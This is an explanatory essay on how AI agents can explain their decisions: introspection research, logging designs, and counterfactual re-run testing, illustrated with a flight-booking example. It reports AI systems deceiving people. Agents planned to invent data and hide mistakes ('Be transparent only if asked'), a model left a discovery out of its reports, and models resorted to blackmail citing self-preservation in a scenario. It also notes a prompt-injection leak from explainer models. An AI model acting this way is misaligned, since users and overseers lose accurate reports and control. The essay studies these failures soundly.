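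In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as "bread", to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false alarms. In an experiment closer to asking "Why did you do that?", he inserted an out-of-place word into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected the word's concept into the activations for the earlier text, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. This suggests that the model's answer drew on something in its earlier internal state, even though the reason it gave was made up.

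Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that such results fall short of introspection. They set two conditions:

- The test must require privileged access, so that nobody could get the right answer from the input alone.
- The report must come from a second-order representation, meaning one that is about the model's own states and does not merely vary with them.

Singh and colleagues applied controls for the first condition to two experiments by other researchers. In one, Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the sentences' input representations, before the model had processed them, and the classifier did as well as the model or better. In the other, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, models predicted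 how strongly a false statement in the prompt ("the capital of France is Rome") competed with what they had learned. On one measure with three possible answers, Llama 3-70B was right 46 per cent of the time, while a classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50 per cent of the time.

The three positive results do better on this condition than the two that Singh and colleagues re-examined. They accept that Binder's models meet it, and that Lindsey's design does too, because an injection leaves no sign in the prompt. They also credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the input. Their doubts are mainly about the second condition. Binder's models might predict their own answer by working it out internally, as a person might answer "What would you order?" by choosing from the menu. Plunkett's models might be repeating stored facts about themselves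 without observing anything, a possibility that Plunkett and colleagues also raise.

Lindsey's models might have noticed only that something was unusual. To test this, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept without any tampering. Four models with public weights often reported an injection in these trials too, even after instructions explaining the difference. The Claude models that Lindsey used were not available for this test, so his result still stands for them, but it may have the simpler explanation that they noticed only something unusual.

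The second condition is probably stricter than necessary for someone who wants to know why an agent booked flight A. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too high. That would not be introspection in their sense, but it would be useful to a user if it was reliable. The user needs a report that depends on what caused the booking and is specific enough to be useful. The experiments are less encouraging about specificity. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), whose work Singh and colleagues discuss, argue that models can detect something odd without being able to identify the concept. A report that "something other than price affected my choice" would help, but the user would not know from it to check the order of the list.

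### When accurate self-report appears

The dispute so far treats self-report as something a model can or can't do. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, watched it appear during training. They used the invented characters again, with 100 of them and five features for each kind of item. A character's liking for an item x was

U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

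where xᵢ is the item's value on feature i (the price of a washing machine, say), minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that feature's range, and pᵢ is a random weight that the model never saw. They trained the model to choose as the character would, and worked out from its choices which weights it was in effect using. In a separate conversation, they asked it to state the weights. Two correlations then summed up the result. Decision performance compared the weights in the model's choices with the true ones, and faithfulness compared the weights in its choices with those it stated.

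After 1,000 training steps, a model with 32 billion parameters chose well (decision performance 0.82) but described its choices badly (faithfulness 0.25). By step 3,000 the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe its choices. Smaller models of the same family learned to choose about as well but never learned to describe their choices accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness, meaning the weights they stated tended to run opposite to the ones they used.

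Matching weights could still be a coincidence, so Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a shared cause. They trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, with one accurate and one inaccurate self-reporter in each pair, and estimated which internal components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones, where the preferences may have been stored too late in the network for the reporting process to reach. A score for the overlap between the two tasks averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. A 14-billion-parameter model could not report accurately after ordinary training, but its self-reports became much more accurate when the researchers trained only its earlier layers.

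This is the most detailed evidence so far against the blanket claim that models cannot explain themselves. It is also a warning, because at step 1,000 a user would have found the agent's choices good and had no reason to suspect its account of them. The setting is also narrow, since the models reported, as five numbers, stable preferences they had learned from thousands of examples. "Why did you book A?" is about a single event, which may have been caused by a truncated list or a slow website rather than by a preference. An agent could accurately report that it weighs price heavily and still be wrong about why it missed flight C.

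### Confabulation and concealment

In all these cases the model seems to lack the information or to be unable to use it, but an agent may also have the information and leave it out. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. One report was about the summaries that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during training so that it could continue long tasks. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reports that "many" of these summaries included instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour.

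*OpenAI披露GPT-5.6 Sol异常行为* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes two cases. An agent building a financial model could not find the historical data the user had asked for. It wrote in its summary that it might have to create a "Historical Data" sheet itself and fill it with plausible figures for 2024. It then added, in the words Forlini quotes, "Be transparent only if asked", and wrote that the final reply need only link to the file. Another agent, compiling a supplier catalogue without internet access, noticed that its sources might not match their labels. It noted that it should not mention the problem unless necessary.

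Each agent had identified the problem correctly, written it down, and planned to leave it out of the answer, so these are not confabulations. This distinction doesn't depend on whether a language model can intend to deceive, because the same summary contains both the accurate statement and the instruction to omit it. IT之家 reports that later instances of the model did not always follow such notes and that OpenAI has fixed this particular behaviour.

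The phrase "only if asked" suggests that a direct question might have brought out the truth. This is a limited point in favour of letting users question agents, because a user who receives a finished workbook has no reason to ask whether the agent invented last year's figures, and "How did you build this?" might not count as asking. If a later summary kept the invented figures but dropped the note about where they came from, the next instance would find a sheet marked "Historical Data". It could then tell the user in apparent good faith that the figures were historical, which would be confabulation rather than concealment.

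It is hard to say how often agents conceal things. *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) describes a constructed test in which models played research agents that had made a dangerous discovery and were told that their progress reports often leaked to the military. GPT-5.6 left the discovery out of 93 per cent of its reports. The situation was extreme, and some people would approve of the omission, but the organisation relying on the reports would not have known about it. Three other models rarely deleted the discovery and always said so when they did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* studies a milder setting, in which models report on whether they followed their instructions, and attributes most errors to "honest confusion".

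The two failures need different safeguards. A confabulating agent lacks evidence, so a builder can help by keeping the search results and the original reasoning in the prompt when the user asks "Why?". An agent that is concealing something already has the evidence, and giving it more will not make it disclose any. The user then needs a record that the agent cannot edit, and a person or another system to read it. That record should include the summaries, because in OpenAI's case the agents had written there what they planned to leave out.

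## Answering from a record of what the agent did

More than fifty years ago, programs could already answer "Why did you do that?" from a record of what they had done. One of them was SHRDLU, the subject of Terry Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971). It moved toy blocks with a simulated robot arm and discussed its moves with a person at a keyboard. *SHRDLU the Robot* reprints a dialogue in which Winograd asks why the program picked up a green pyramid, and it answers, "To get rid of it." As he keeps asking why, SHRDLU explains that it moved the pyramid to clear off a red cube, cleared the cube to put it on a green one, and did that to build a stack. It says it built the stack because he asked it to.

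Each "why" moves one step up a chain of goals that ends at the user's request. SHRDLU set up these goals to choose its moves, so it can answer faithfully by reading them back instead of working out a sensible reason afterwards.

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, could also move down the chain. One of its rules was that if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the "history tree" that MYCIN built during each consultation. Each node represented a goal, such as identifying the organism, and listed the questions MYCIN had asked, the rules it had tried, and why any of those rules had failed.

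In one example, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists three facts it already has, and shows the rule that needs a fourth. A second WHY moves up to the next goal, which explains that MYCIN needs the category to identify the organism. The doctor then moves down by typing HOW, which shows where a fact came from. MYCIN cites a rule for one fact, and for another it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question. The failed rules also let it answer some "why not" questions by showing what stopped it from reaching a different conclusion.

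These answers covered only what the developers had written as rules. MYCIN could show that it had used a rule, but the tree contained no medical reasons for the rule. At first it also couldn't explain its choice of drugs this way, because the developers had written that part as ordinary program code.

### Finding where the user and the agent disagree

A doctor using MYCIN has to decide which step to question. Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, designed an exchange that leads to the point of disagreement. It is for BDI agents, which choose actions using stored beliefs, desires (their goals) and intentions (the plans they have adopted). In the simple language that Dennis and Oren use, a plan has the form

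B → [U, do(a)],

where B is the set of beliefs that must hold before the agent can use the plan, U the changes the plan makes to those beliefs, and a the action. The agent repeats three steps: it takes in what it perceives, selects the first plan on its list whose conditions hold, and carries out that plan.

Nothing in this cycle is random. Two parties who agree on the plans, their order and what the agent perceived will therefore expect the same actions. If they expect different ones, they must disagree about one of those three things, and the dialogue works backwards to find it. Each party has its own version of the run and can make these moves:

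| One party's move | Possible replies |
|---|---|
| Asks why action A happened | A did not happen; or plan P led to it |
| Asks why A did not happen | A did happen; or "Why should it have?" |
| States that the agent selected plan P | Accept; ask why; "I have no such plan"; or name another plan, after which either party can state which one takes precedence |
| Asks why the agent selected P | List the beliefs that triggered it |
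| States that belief B held during some period | Accept; ask why; or deny it |
| Asks why B held, or did not | Name the plan that changed the belief, or state that the agent perceived the change |

In one sample dialogue, a Mars rover has stopped at a waypoint, and the user asks why it did not drive on at step 17. The rover asks why it should have. The user names the plan for driving on, which requires that the rover is at the waypoint, has the goal of reaching the next location and believes the terrain is safe. The rover agrees about its position and goal, but says the terrain was unsafe from step 15. The user asks why, and the dialogue ends with the rover answering that it perceived this at step 15. The user now knows that they were wrong to assume the terrain was still safe. In another dialogue, about a robot that inspected barrels instead of a wall, the user and the robot know the same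 two plans, but the user had thought that the wall came first.

Dennis and Oren prove that every such dialogue ends, because each question either closes or leads to an earlier step. The number of moves grows at most in proportion to g·T·k, for g conditions per plan, T time steps and k plans. They also prove that when the parties disagree about an action, some dialogue will reach the underlying difference in plans, order or perception. The proof assumes that both parties apply the plans correctly, which a person may not do. The sample dialogues came from two programs, one labelled "human", so they don't show how well people would handle such a dialogue.

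If the flight agent worked this way, a user who asked "Why not C?" could learn whether the search had returned C and whether the agent ranked "book the first flight that fits" above "compare prices".

### What a language-model agent should log

A language-model agent has no such list of plans to consult. Its trace shows which pages it opened and what it booked, but the model may never have written down a reason. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) gives the example of an email that an agent sent while the user was away. A list of tool calls may not show whether the user had approved the email or the agent had guessed from indirect evidence that the user would want it sent.

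According to the 2026 survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, agent logs need to cover exchanges with the model, tool use and messages between agents, which ordinary software logs do not cover. For questions about why an agent took one action rather than another, Chaduvula and colleagues also want a record of the actions it could have taken and the state of the task at that point. In their tests, inconsistent tracking of that state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones.

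For the decision to book flight A, a useful log might contain five entries:

| Entry | Type of information | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constraints, in the user's words | Arrive before noon; pay at most €250 |
| 2 | Options, as the site returned them | 12 flights, with A first (€240, 10:50) and C ninth (€205, 11:05) |
| 3 | Text that the harness gave the model | The user's request and all 12 flights |
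| 4 | Reason the model wrote before acting | "A meets both conditions. Booking it." |
| 5 | Action and result | Booked A; the airline confirmed it at €240 |

The harness should write all of these except the reason, which it should copy word for word. *Making Software Meaningful* recommends recording values from execution rather than from the agent's description of what it observed. *TraceCoder* (2026), a system for writing code, stores errors from the tool that reports them without passing them through the model. If the flight agent summarised the search results for its own log, it might leave out C, and the log would then support the agent's mistake.

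The user's constraints may come from much earlier in the conversation. *Tracybot* (2026) points out that developers often discuss a change with a coding agent over several messages and end with something like "Go with the first option". Tracybot therefore stores the preceding discussion with the resulting code. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) goes further and records each design decision as a separate entry that the programmer can edit, along with a specification of how the code should behave.

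The log also has to exist outside the model's prompt. After one form of compaction, a coding agent in *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) could see that it had read a file but not what it had concluded from it.

### Reasons written before the action

A reason that the model writes before acting is better evidence of why it acted than one it writes afterwards. The earlier text is in the model's prompt when it chooses the action, so it can influence the choice. The earlier text also can't be influenced by the outcome. Once the user has complained about the price, the model may write a reason that answers the complaint, but it wrote entry 4 before anyone complained.

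A builder can make the agent write such a reason. *Making Software Meaningful* suggests letting an experimental coding agent commit a change only after it links the change to a hypothesis it formed in advance. A booking tool could similarly block payment until the agent had named the cheapest alternative and explained why it rejected that option. This might have prevented the flight agent's mistake, because the agent would have had to look for C.

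Even so, an earlier reason can leave out what influenced the agent, as with the hints that Turpin and colleagues planted, or contradict the action, so it does not prove why the agent acted. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), a study of groups of agents, selected each action separately from the model's written answer, so the two could differ. When other agents could read the reasons, 27.2 per cent of honest agents' decisions did not match the reason the model had written. The researchers had the model write a new reason to fit the action in 11.0 per cent of decisions, and the other 16.2 per cent had no reason.

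Ordinary agents write out the action themselves and probably contradict their reasons less often. But anyone reading that log without knowing its history would mistake the replacement reasons for the originals. A log should show when the model wrote each reason and whether the action was already in its context.

### The same model or a separate explainer

A builder can send the user's question to the agent's own model or to a separate explainer that reads the log. The agent's model may have some information about its choice that a separate explainer lacks, at least while the relevant passage is still in its prompt. But the prompt may also contain the agent's earlier explanation, which the model may repeat. A separate explainer can start without that explanation and compare the agent's claims with the log.

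*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) warns that people who want to correct a fault need to know whether an explanation describes the actual decision process or only what an outside observer could work out. An explanation that uses the agent's own model may still not describe the actual process.

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) shows how explanations can fail when a separate model writes them. The agent in the study, which is not a language model, tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. At each step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini received the agent's estimate of demand, the latest reading, a forecast and the action, and wrote one sentence to explain the action. The researchers then added 600 megawatts to each reading for ten steps, which shifted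 the agent's estimate by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations from those steps mentioned that the readings might be wrong. In one, GPT-4o cited the false figure and called the action "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick".

In another test, the explainers received actions that went the wrong way, such as increasing generation just before demand fell. They justified 51 of the 60 actions. They cited correct figures but did not assess whether the actions made sense.

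This is weaker evidence than it seems. The prompt asked why the agent had chosen the action, which implies that there was a good reason, and told the model to focus on practical implications and "not the math". The explainers also had no information on how demand changed next or how the agent's planner ranked the alternatives, which is how the researchers defined a wrong action. The shift in the estimate was only about 0.9 per cent of the grid's capacity, and nobody checked whether a simple statistical test would have detected it. The named models are now old. Raval and colleagues suggest asking the explainer whether the action was justified, or having it compare the action with the next-best one, but they tested neither.

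An explainer asked only for a reason will usually give one. A builder who wants it to check the action has to ask for that and provide something to check against, such as the full list of fares. A flight agent's log also contains text from the booking site, which could include instructions to the explainer. In small informal tests, Raval and colleagues found that text in a data field attached to the readings could make all three models reveal information from their prompts.

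### Context, tools and history

Two agents let users ask questions while a task is running. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user types /btw ("by the way") and a question. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Interactive mode*, Claude answers from the conversation so far, including tool results, without interrupting the main task. It gives one response, cannot use tools while answering, and adds nothing to the conversation history. OpenClaw, the agent in the inbox incident, has a command modelled on this one. According to OpenClaw's *BTW side questions*, the command takes a snapshot of the session and runs a separate query, with an instruction to the model not to continue the unfinished task.

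Both commands normally use the conversation, not an independent log. This helps with a question like "Why that one?", which makes sense only in light of earlier messages. But the conversation may contain a false explanation, and compaction may have removed the search results. An explainer given only the log avoids these problems but may misunderstand the question. For the flight agent, a reasonable compromise is to give the explainer the log and the user's messages, without the agent's earlier explanations. Claude Code has a version of the log-only design. If the user has opened the transcript of a subagent (a helper working on part of the task), /btw answers from that transcript.

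An explainer without tools can't change anything, so it is safe to question in the middle of a task, but it also can't look anything up. *LogDx-CI* (2026) tested language models on diagnosing failed software builds from shortened logs. With one shortening method, the score was 0.349 from the shortened log alone and 0.735 when the model could use tools to look for more. With the best shortening methods, tools added less than 0.1 to the score. Agent traces differ from build logs, but looking things up probably also helps an explainer most when its prompt lacks something important. Tools that can read the agent's log but not change anything would let the explainer do this without much risk.

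Claude Code answers side questions without tools, but the user can pass one to a background subagent that has them. In OpenClaw, tool access depends on the underlying program. With OpenAI's Codex, a side question keeps the session's tools and permissions, and the model is instructed not to treat the main task as something to carry out. Withholding the tools seems safer after an incident in which OpenClaw probably lost an instruction.

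Keeping a side question and its answer out of the agent's working history prevents a casual question from changing the task, and a wrong explanation from being treated as fact in later prompts. But if the question exposes a mistake, the working history won't include that information. OpenClaw advises users to ask in the main session when the answer should affect later work. Side questions and answers also disappear from OpenClaw after a reload, and from Claude Code's terminal when the user exits. If an agent spends money, it would be better to save these exchanges in the log, outside the model's prompt, so that the user can later prove what the agent said.

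A user who doesn't suspect a problem won't ask about it. In Claude Code's optional "You should know" feature, a side agent rereads the conversation from time to time and looks for something the user may have missed, such as a trade-off that Claude made without mentioning it. A similar side agent could tell the flight user about C without being asked.

### Tools for reading coding-agent traces

Several systems from 2026 help people find answers in the traces of coding agents, mainly by making the traces easier to read. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who doubted summaries written by the agent because they made claims without verifiable evidence. The researchers then built VibeTrace, which draws a run as a diagram of actions, marks failures in red and links each action to its record. They gave 20 people ten multiple-choice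 questions about real traces, half with the diagram and half with the ordinary log. Accuracy was 95 per cent with the diagram and 76 per cent with the log, and the average time per question was 44.0 seconds with the diagram, compared with 99.7 seconds with the log.

Eight experienced users also tried VibeTrace on longer tasks. They typically started with the conversation, used the overview to find the relevant part of the run, then looked at the details. They wanted answers to particular questions and had little interest in reconstructing the whole run, which suggests an answer with links to the relevant log entries would suit them.

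*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts the debugger, a tool that lets programmers pause a program and inspect it, for AI agents. Developers can stop an agent before a model or tool call, edit the call and continue. In a study with 12 participants, the success rate for finding bugs in the agent's own program was 60 per cent with AgentStepper and 17 per cent with conventional tools. Scores for understanding what the agent had done were almost the same (67 and 64 per cent).

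*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) is the study closest to asking a separate model "Why?" Twenty participants each examined three failed runs: one as a raw trace, one with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one with a report from Joshi's system, which classifies the failure, draws a diagram of the run and recommends a fix. The table shows how often they identified the cause.

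| Participants | Raw trace | Chatbot's explanation | Joshi's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical | 18% | 52% | 76% |

Even an ordinary chatbot helped people a lot, especially those without technical training. But many of the failures Joshi collected were easy to explain. In 18 of 32, the agent had reached its limit on attempts, which Joshi had set as low as one in some runs. In all three studies, people mostly had to follow a run or find an error in it. It is harder to find out why a model chose one acceptable option over another, since the trace may not contain the answer.

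### Recorded, inferred or unknown

The log is enough to reject the flight agent's claim that A was the cheapest flight arriving before noon. A few lines of code can take the flights in entry 2, keep those that land before noon and find the lowest price:

min{price(f) : arrival(f) < 12:00} = €205, for flight C.

Since A cost €240, the claim is false, and the system should not pass it on to the user. Entry 3 shows that the model received all 12 flights, so the harness did not cut C from the list. Entry 4 contains no price comparison. This suggests that the agent stopped looking once it had found an acceptable flight, but the model could have compared prices without recording it.

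A reply can show how certain each part is by giving every sentence one of three labels:

- **Recorded** means that a log entry, or a calculation from log entries, establishes the statement.
- **Inferred** means that the entries make the statement likely but leave other possibilities open.
- **Unknown** means that the log cannot settle the question.

The flight agent's answer to "Why did you book A?" would then be:

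- **Recorded (entry 2):** "Flight C also lands before noon and costs €35 less, so A was not the cheapest."
- **Recorded (entry 4):** "Before booking, I wrote that A met both your conditions."
- **Inferred (entry 4):** "I probably did not compare prices, because my note mentions only your conditions."
- **Unknown:** "The log does not show whether I chose A because it was at the top of the list."

The log shows that the agent wrote the reason in entry 4, but not that this reason caused the booking. "I booked A because it met both conditions" is therefore at best an inference, though it is easy to mislabel as a recorded fact.

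The model should not have the final say on the labels, because it can label a guess as recorded. Software can reject a "recorded" sentence if the entry it cites doesn't exist or contains different figures. MYCIN's "You said so" similarly gave the doctor a question number to look up, so that the claim could be checked. Checking whether an entry supports a sentence without figures is harder, and may require a second model or a user willing to open the entry. The user studies did not test labels like these, and some users may ignore them. But a user who reads "unknown" at least learns that the log doesn't contain the answer, and that finding out whether the order of the list mattered would require rerunning the agent with the flights rearranged.

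## Testing an explanation by changing the situation and running the agent again

Rearranging the flights and running the agent again is a counterfactual test, which changes one thing in the situation to see whether the agent's action changes. The test doesn't rely on the agent's account, so it can expose a plausible but false explanation.

### The test step by step

For the flight agent, a tester would do the following:

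1. State the suspected cause as a claim that could turn out to be false. "The agent chose A because it came first" implies that a different order would often lead to a different choice.
2. Change only that. The tester moves C from ninth place to first and leaves the request, the instructions, the fares and the times alone.
3. Run the agent many times on the original list and equally often on the changed one, with payment switched off.
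4. Compare how often the agent chooses A in each set of runs.
5. Test rival causes that could have produced the same result.

Suppose the agent chooses A in 27 of 30 runs with the original list and in 4 of 30 with C at the top. (These rates are invented.) The difference is

27/30 − 4/30 ≈ 0.77,

or 77 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 60 to 93 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. List order mattered.

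The result doesn't yet show how it mattered. The agent might pay little attention to results as far down as the ninth, or it might stop at the first flight that meets the user's conditions. Further tests can separate these possibilities and check some rival causes:

| Change to the list | Runs in which the agent chose A |
|---|---|
| None | 27 of 30 |
| C first, A second | 4 of 30 |
| A first, C second | 26 of 30 |
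| The ten flights other than A and C in a new order | 28 of 30 |
| Airline names of A and C exchanged | 27 of 30 |

The agent still took A when C was in second place, so C's low position was not the main problem. The agent probably takes the first flight that fits. Telling it to compare the fares of all suitable flights might fix this, and the tester can check by adding that instruction and running the agent again.

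These rates describe what the agent tends to do in this situation. They make it very likely that list order affected the user's booking, but they can't prove it for that single run. The agent could report the result under a fourth label, alongside "recorded", "inferred" and "unknown": "Tested: with C at the top of the list, I chose A in 4 of 30 runs instead of 27."

Real models behave like this too. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-8B, that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when that show came first in the list, and in 4 of 30 when it came last. Its written reasoning gave the show's fame as the reason for the choice.

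Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested shopping agents in a mock online shop, shuffling eight products and varying their prices, ratings and tags (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Position still mattered when the models received a plain ranked list instead of a web page, and when the researchers told them to ignore position. These preferences can change quickly. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash turned a preference for the bottom row into a preference for the top, so a tester has to repeat the test when the model changes.

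### Why one re-run proves little

Moving C to the top and running the agent once more can mislead the tester. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can act differently when nothing has changed. If it chose A in half of its runs regardless of the order, a single re-run would seem to confirm the tester's suspicion half the time.

Setting the model's temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero doesn't solve the problem. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that results still varied at temperature zero, partly because of rounding differences in the computation. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of the text. One agent solved 34.4 per cent of its tasks on a first attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9 per cent at least once but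 only 15.5 per cent every time. If a developer made an irrelevant change to this agent and re-ran a failed task, the agent would sometimes succeed, and the developer could easily credit the change.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo. A model reads an agent's failed run and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the state just before that step and let the agent continue five times from the replacement and five times from its original action. The score is

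(successes after the replacement − successes after the original action) / 5.

They had selected failures that tended to recur, but when they restarted these runs at a random step and changed nothing, the agent still succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. In one case, the agent succeeded in three of five runs after its original action, but failed in all five after a model proposed a different refund amount.

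The number of runs a tester needs depends on the size of the effect. With 30 runs on each side and rates near 50 per cent, the margin of error for the difference is about 25 points. That is precise enough for the flight example, but an effect of ten points would be too small to distinguish from chance. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating the necessary number of runs in advance.

### Edits that change too much or too little

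More runs don't help if the edit itself is misleading. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 per cent of its answers. Rewording a single sentence while keeping its meaning changed 14.1 per cent, so the first result doesn't show bias by itself. Any edit to a prompt also changes its wording, and the model may be reacting to that.

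Their remedy is to compare the edit with a harmless one that changes about as much text. When they did this for an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical prompts, only 5 of 120 comparisons remained statistically significant. The method can still detect real effects, such as the clear gender bias it found when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. In the flight example, the harmless edit is reordering the other ten flights. A's rate hardly changed, so the agent wasn't simply reacting to any change in the list.

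An edit can also leave the suspected cause partly in place. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that, in tests of web agents, changing the list of available actions made no difference when the agent's choice also appeared in its history. If a tester deletes A from the search results but an earlier message mentions it, the agent may still try to book A. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses a cleaner edit for search agents. It deletes one document from a ranked list and replays the run from that step, keeping everything earlier identical.

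An agent's written reasons are harder to test, because a model may write a deleted reason again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a fictional scenario where models resort to blackmail, sometimes after writing sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". For each sentence tested, the researchers had the model rewrite its reasoning from that point 100 times, and removed the idea again whenever it came back. Removing self-preservation had almost no effect on what the models did, while removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. So self-preservation probably did not drive the blackmail, even though the models gave it as a reason.

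Macar and colleagues also found that sentences they wrote and inserted into the reasoning usually had little effect, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated in that context had much larger effects. A tester who rewrites the flight agent's note by hand could therefore wrongly conclude that the note made no difference.

In a long run, the tester may not know which step to change. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps everything before a given step, lets the model choose that step again, and continues the run to the end, repeating this many times. Because the agent also chooses every later step again, a harmless early step can appear to be the cause. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome. For the flight agent, that would probably be the choice of A, not the click on "Pay".

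Sometimes a failure happens only when two mistakes occur together. Correcting either one prevents it, so testing them separately assigns full blame to each. Shah instead averages each step's effect over different combinations of the other steps, a method known as Shapley values. In an artificial example with two equally responsible steps, the method gave those steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, and a third step a value of about zero. Shah has checked the method only on artificial examples where the right answer was known.

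### AXIS: a language model questions a simulator

Few people who ask "Why?" want to design an experiment. In AXIS, which Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, tested on self-driving cars, a language model does it for them. It receives the user's question and a record of the traffic, and can send a driving simulator four kinds of query:

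| Query | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| add | Puts in another vehicle with a given start and destination |
| remove | Takes a vehicle out from the beginning |
| whatif | Makes a vehicle carry out a given manoeuvre at a given time |
| what | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

After each query, the model reads the result and writes a provisional explanation. It can then stop or send another query, up to a limit of ten rounds. Most models stopped after about five. Finally, the model combines its findings into one answer.

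In one example, the user asks why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. In a rerun without vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane. When the simulator keeps vehicle 1 but forces vehicle 0 to stay in its lane, safety and efficiency get worse. The model concludes that vehicle 0 moved because vehicle 1 had cut in and was slowing it down. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 gave the plausible but wrong explanation that vehicle 1 had moved ahead, "creating space".

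The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten traffic scenarios. Another model, Claude 3.5, compared the explanations with an expert's and scored their correctness from 1 to 5. AXIS raised the average score for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points (at least 7.7 per cent). Claude 3.5 also used the explanations to predict where the vehicle was going and what it would do next. With AXIS, its accuracy in predicting the destination rose by 14 to 23 percentage points when it used explanations from four of the models, and stayed the same for the fifth. Its predictions of the next action improved for two models and got worse for three.

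These gains are probably somewhat inflated. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the AXIS explanation from the round that Claude 3.5 had scored highest, while the models without a simulator had no rounds to choose from. Picking the best of several attempts raises the average score even if the simulator adds nothing. No people rated the explanations, and Claude 3.5 often marked them down for leaving out exact times and distances, which a passenger might not care about.

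AXIS did worst when another driver behaved irrationally or a vehicle was hidden from view. The models never tested what would happen if a vehicle did something foolish, apparently because they treated every driver as sensible. Such a test can only confirm or reject a cause that someone has thought of. A language-model agent would also need many simulations per query, whereas AXIS runs one.

### CHIVE: explaining unexpected behaviour at scale

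The most thorough use of counterfactual tests on language models so far is CHIVE, the system that Karvonen and colleagues built to find strange behaviour and work out what causes it. It has four stages:

1. **Sampling.** The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. **Screening.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the answers to a prompt. It then writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed.
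3. **Investigation.** The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects new answers, and another model applies the yes/no question to every answer.
4. **Verification.** A separate judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. Investigations used for evaluation need at least 8.

One investigation began with a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B claimed that it returned 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. It then tried other edits:

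| Version of the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with max and min | 87% |
| Both names replaced by a and b | 3% |
| Only max replaced | 17% |
| Only min replaced | 7% |
| Names changed to upper and lower | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |

The names "max" and "min" suggest the limits of a range, and together they misled Gemma even though it did the arithmetic correctly. The rest of the script made no difference. The investigator also rejected the idea that Gemma avoided mentioning a bug to seem helpful. That looks too hasty, because asking it to point out bugs halved the error rate.

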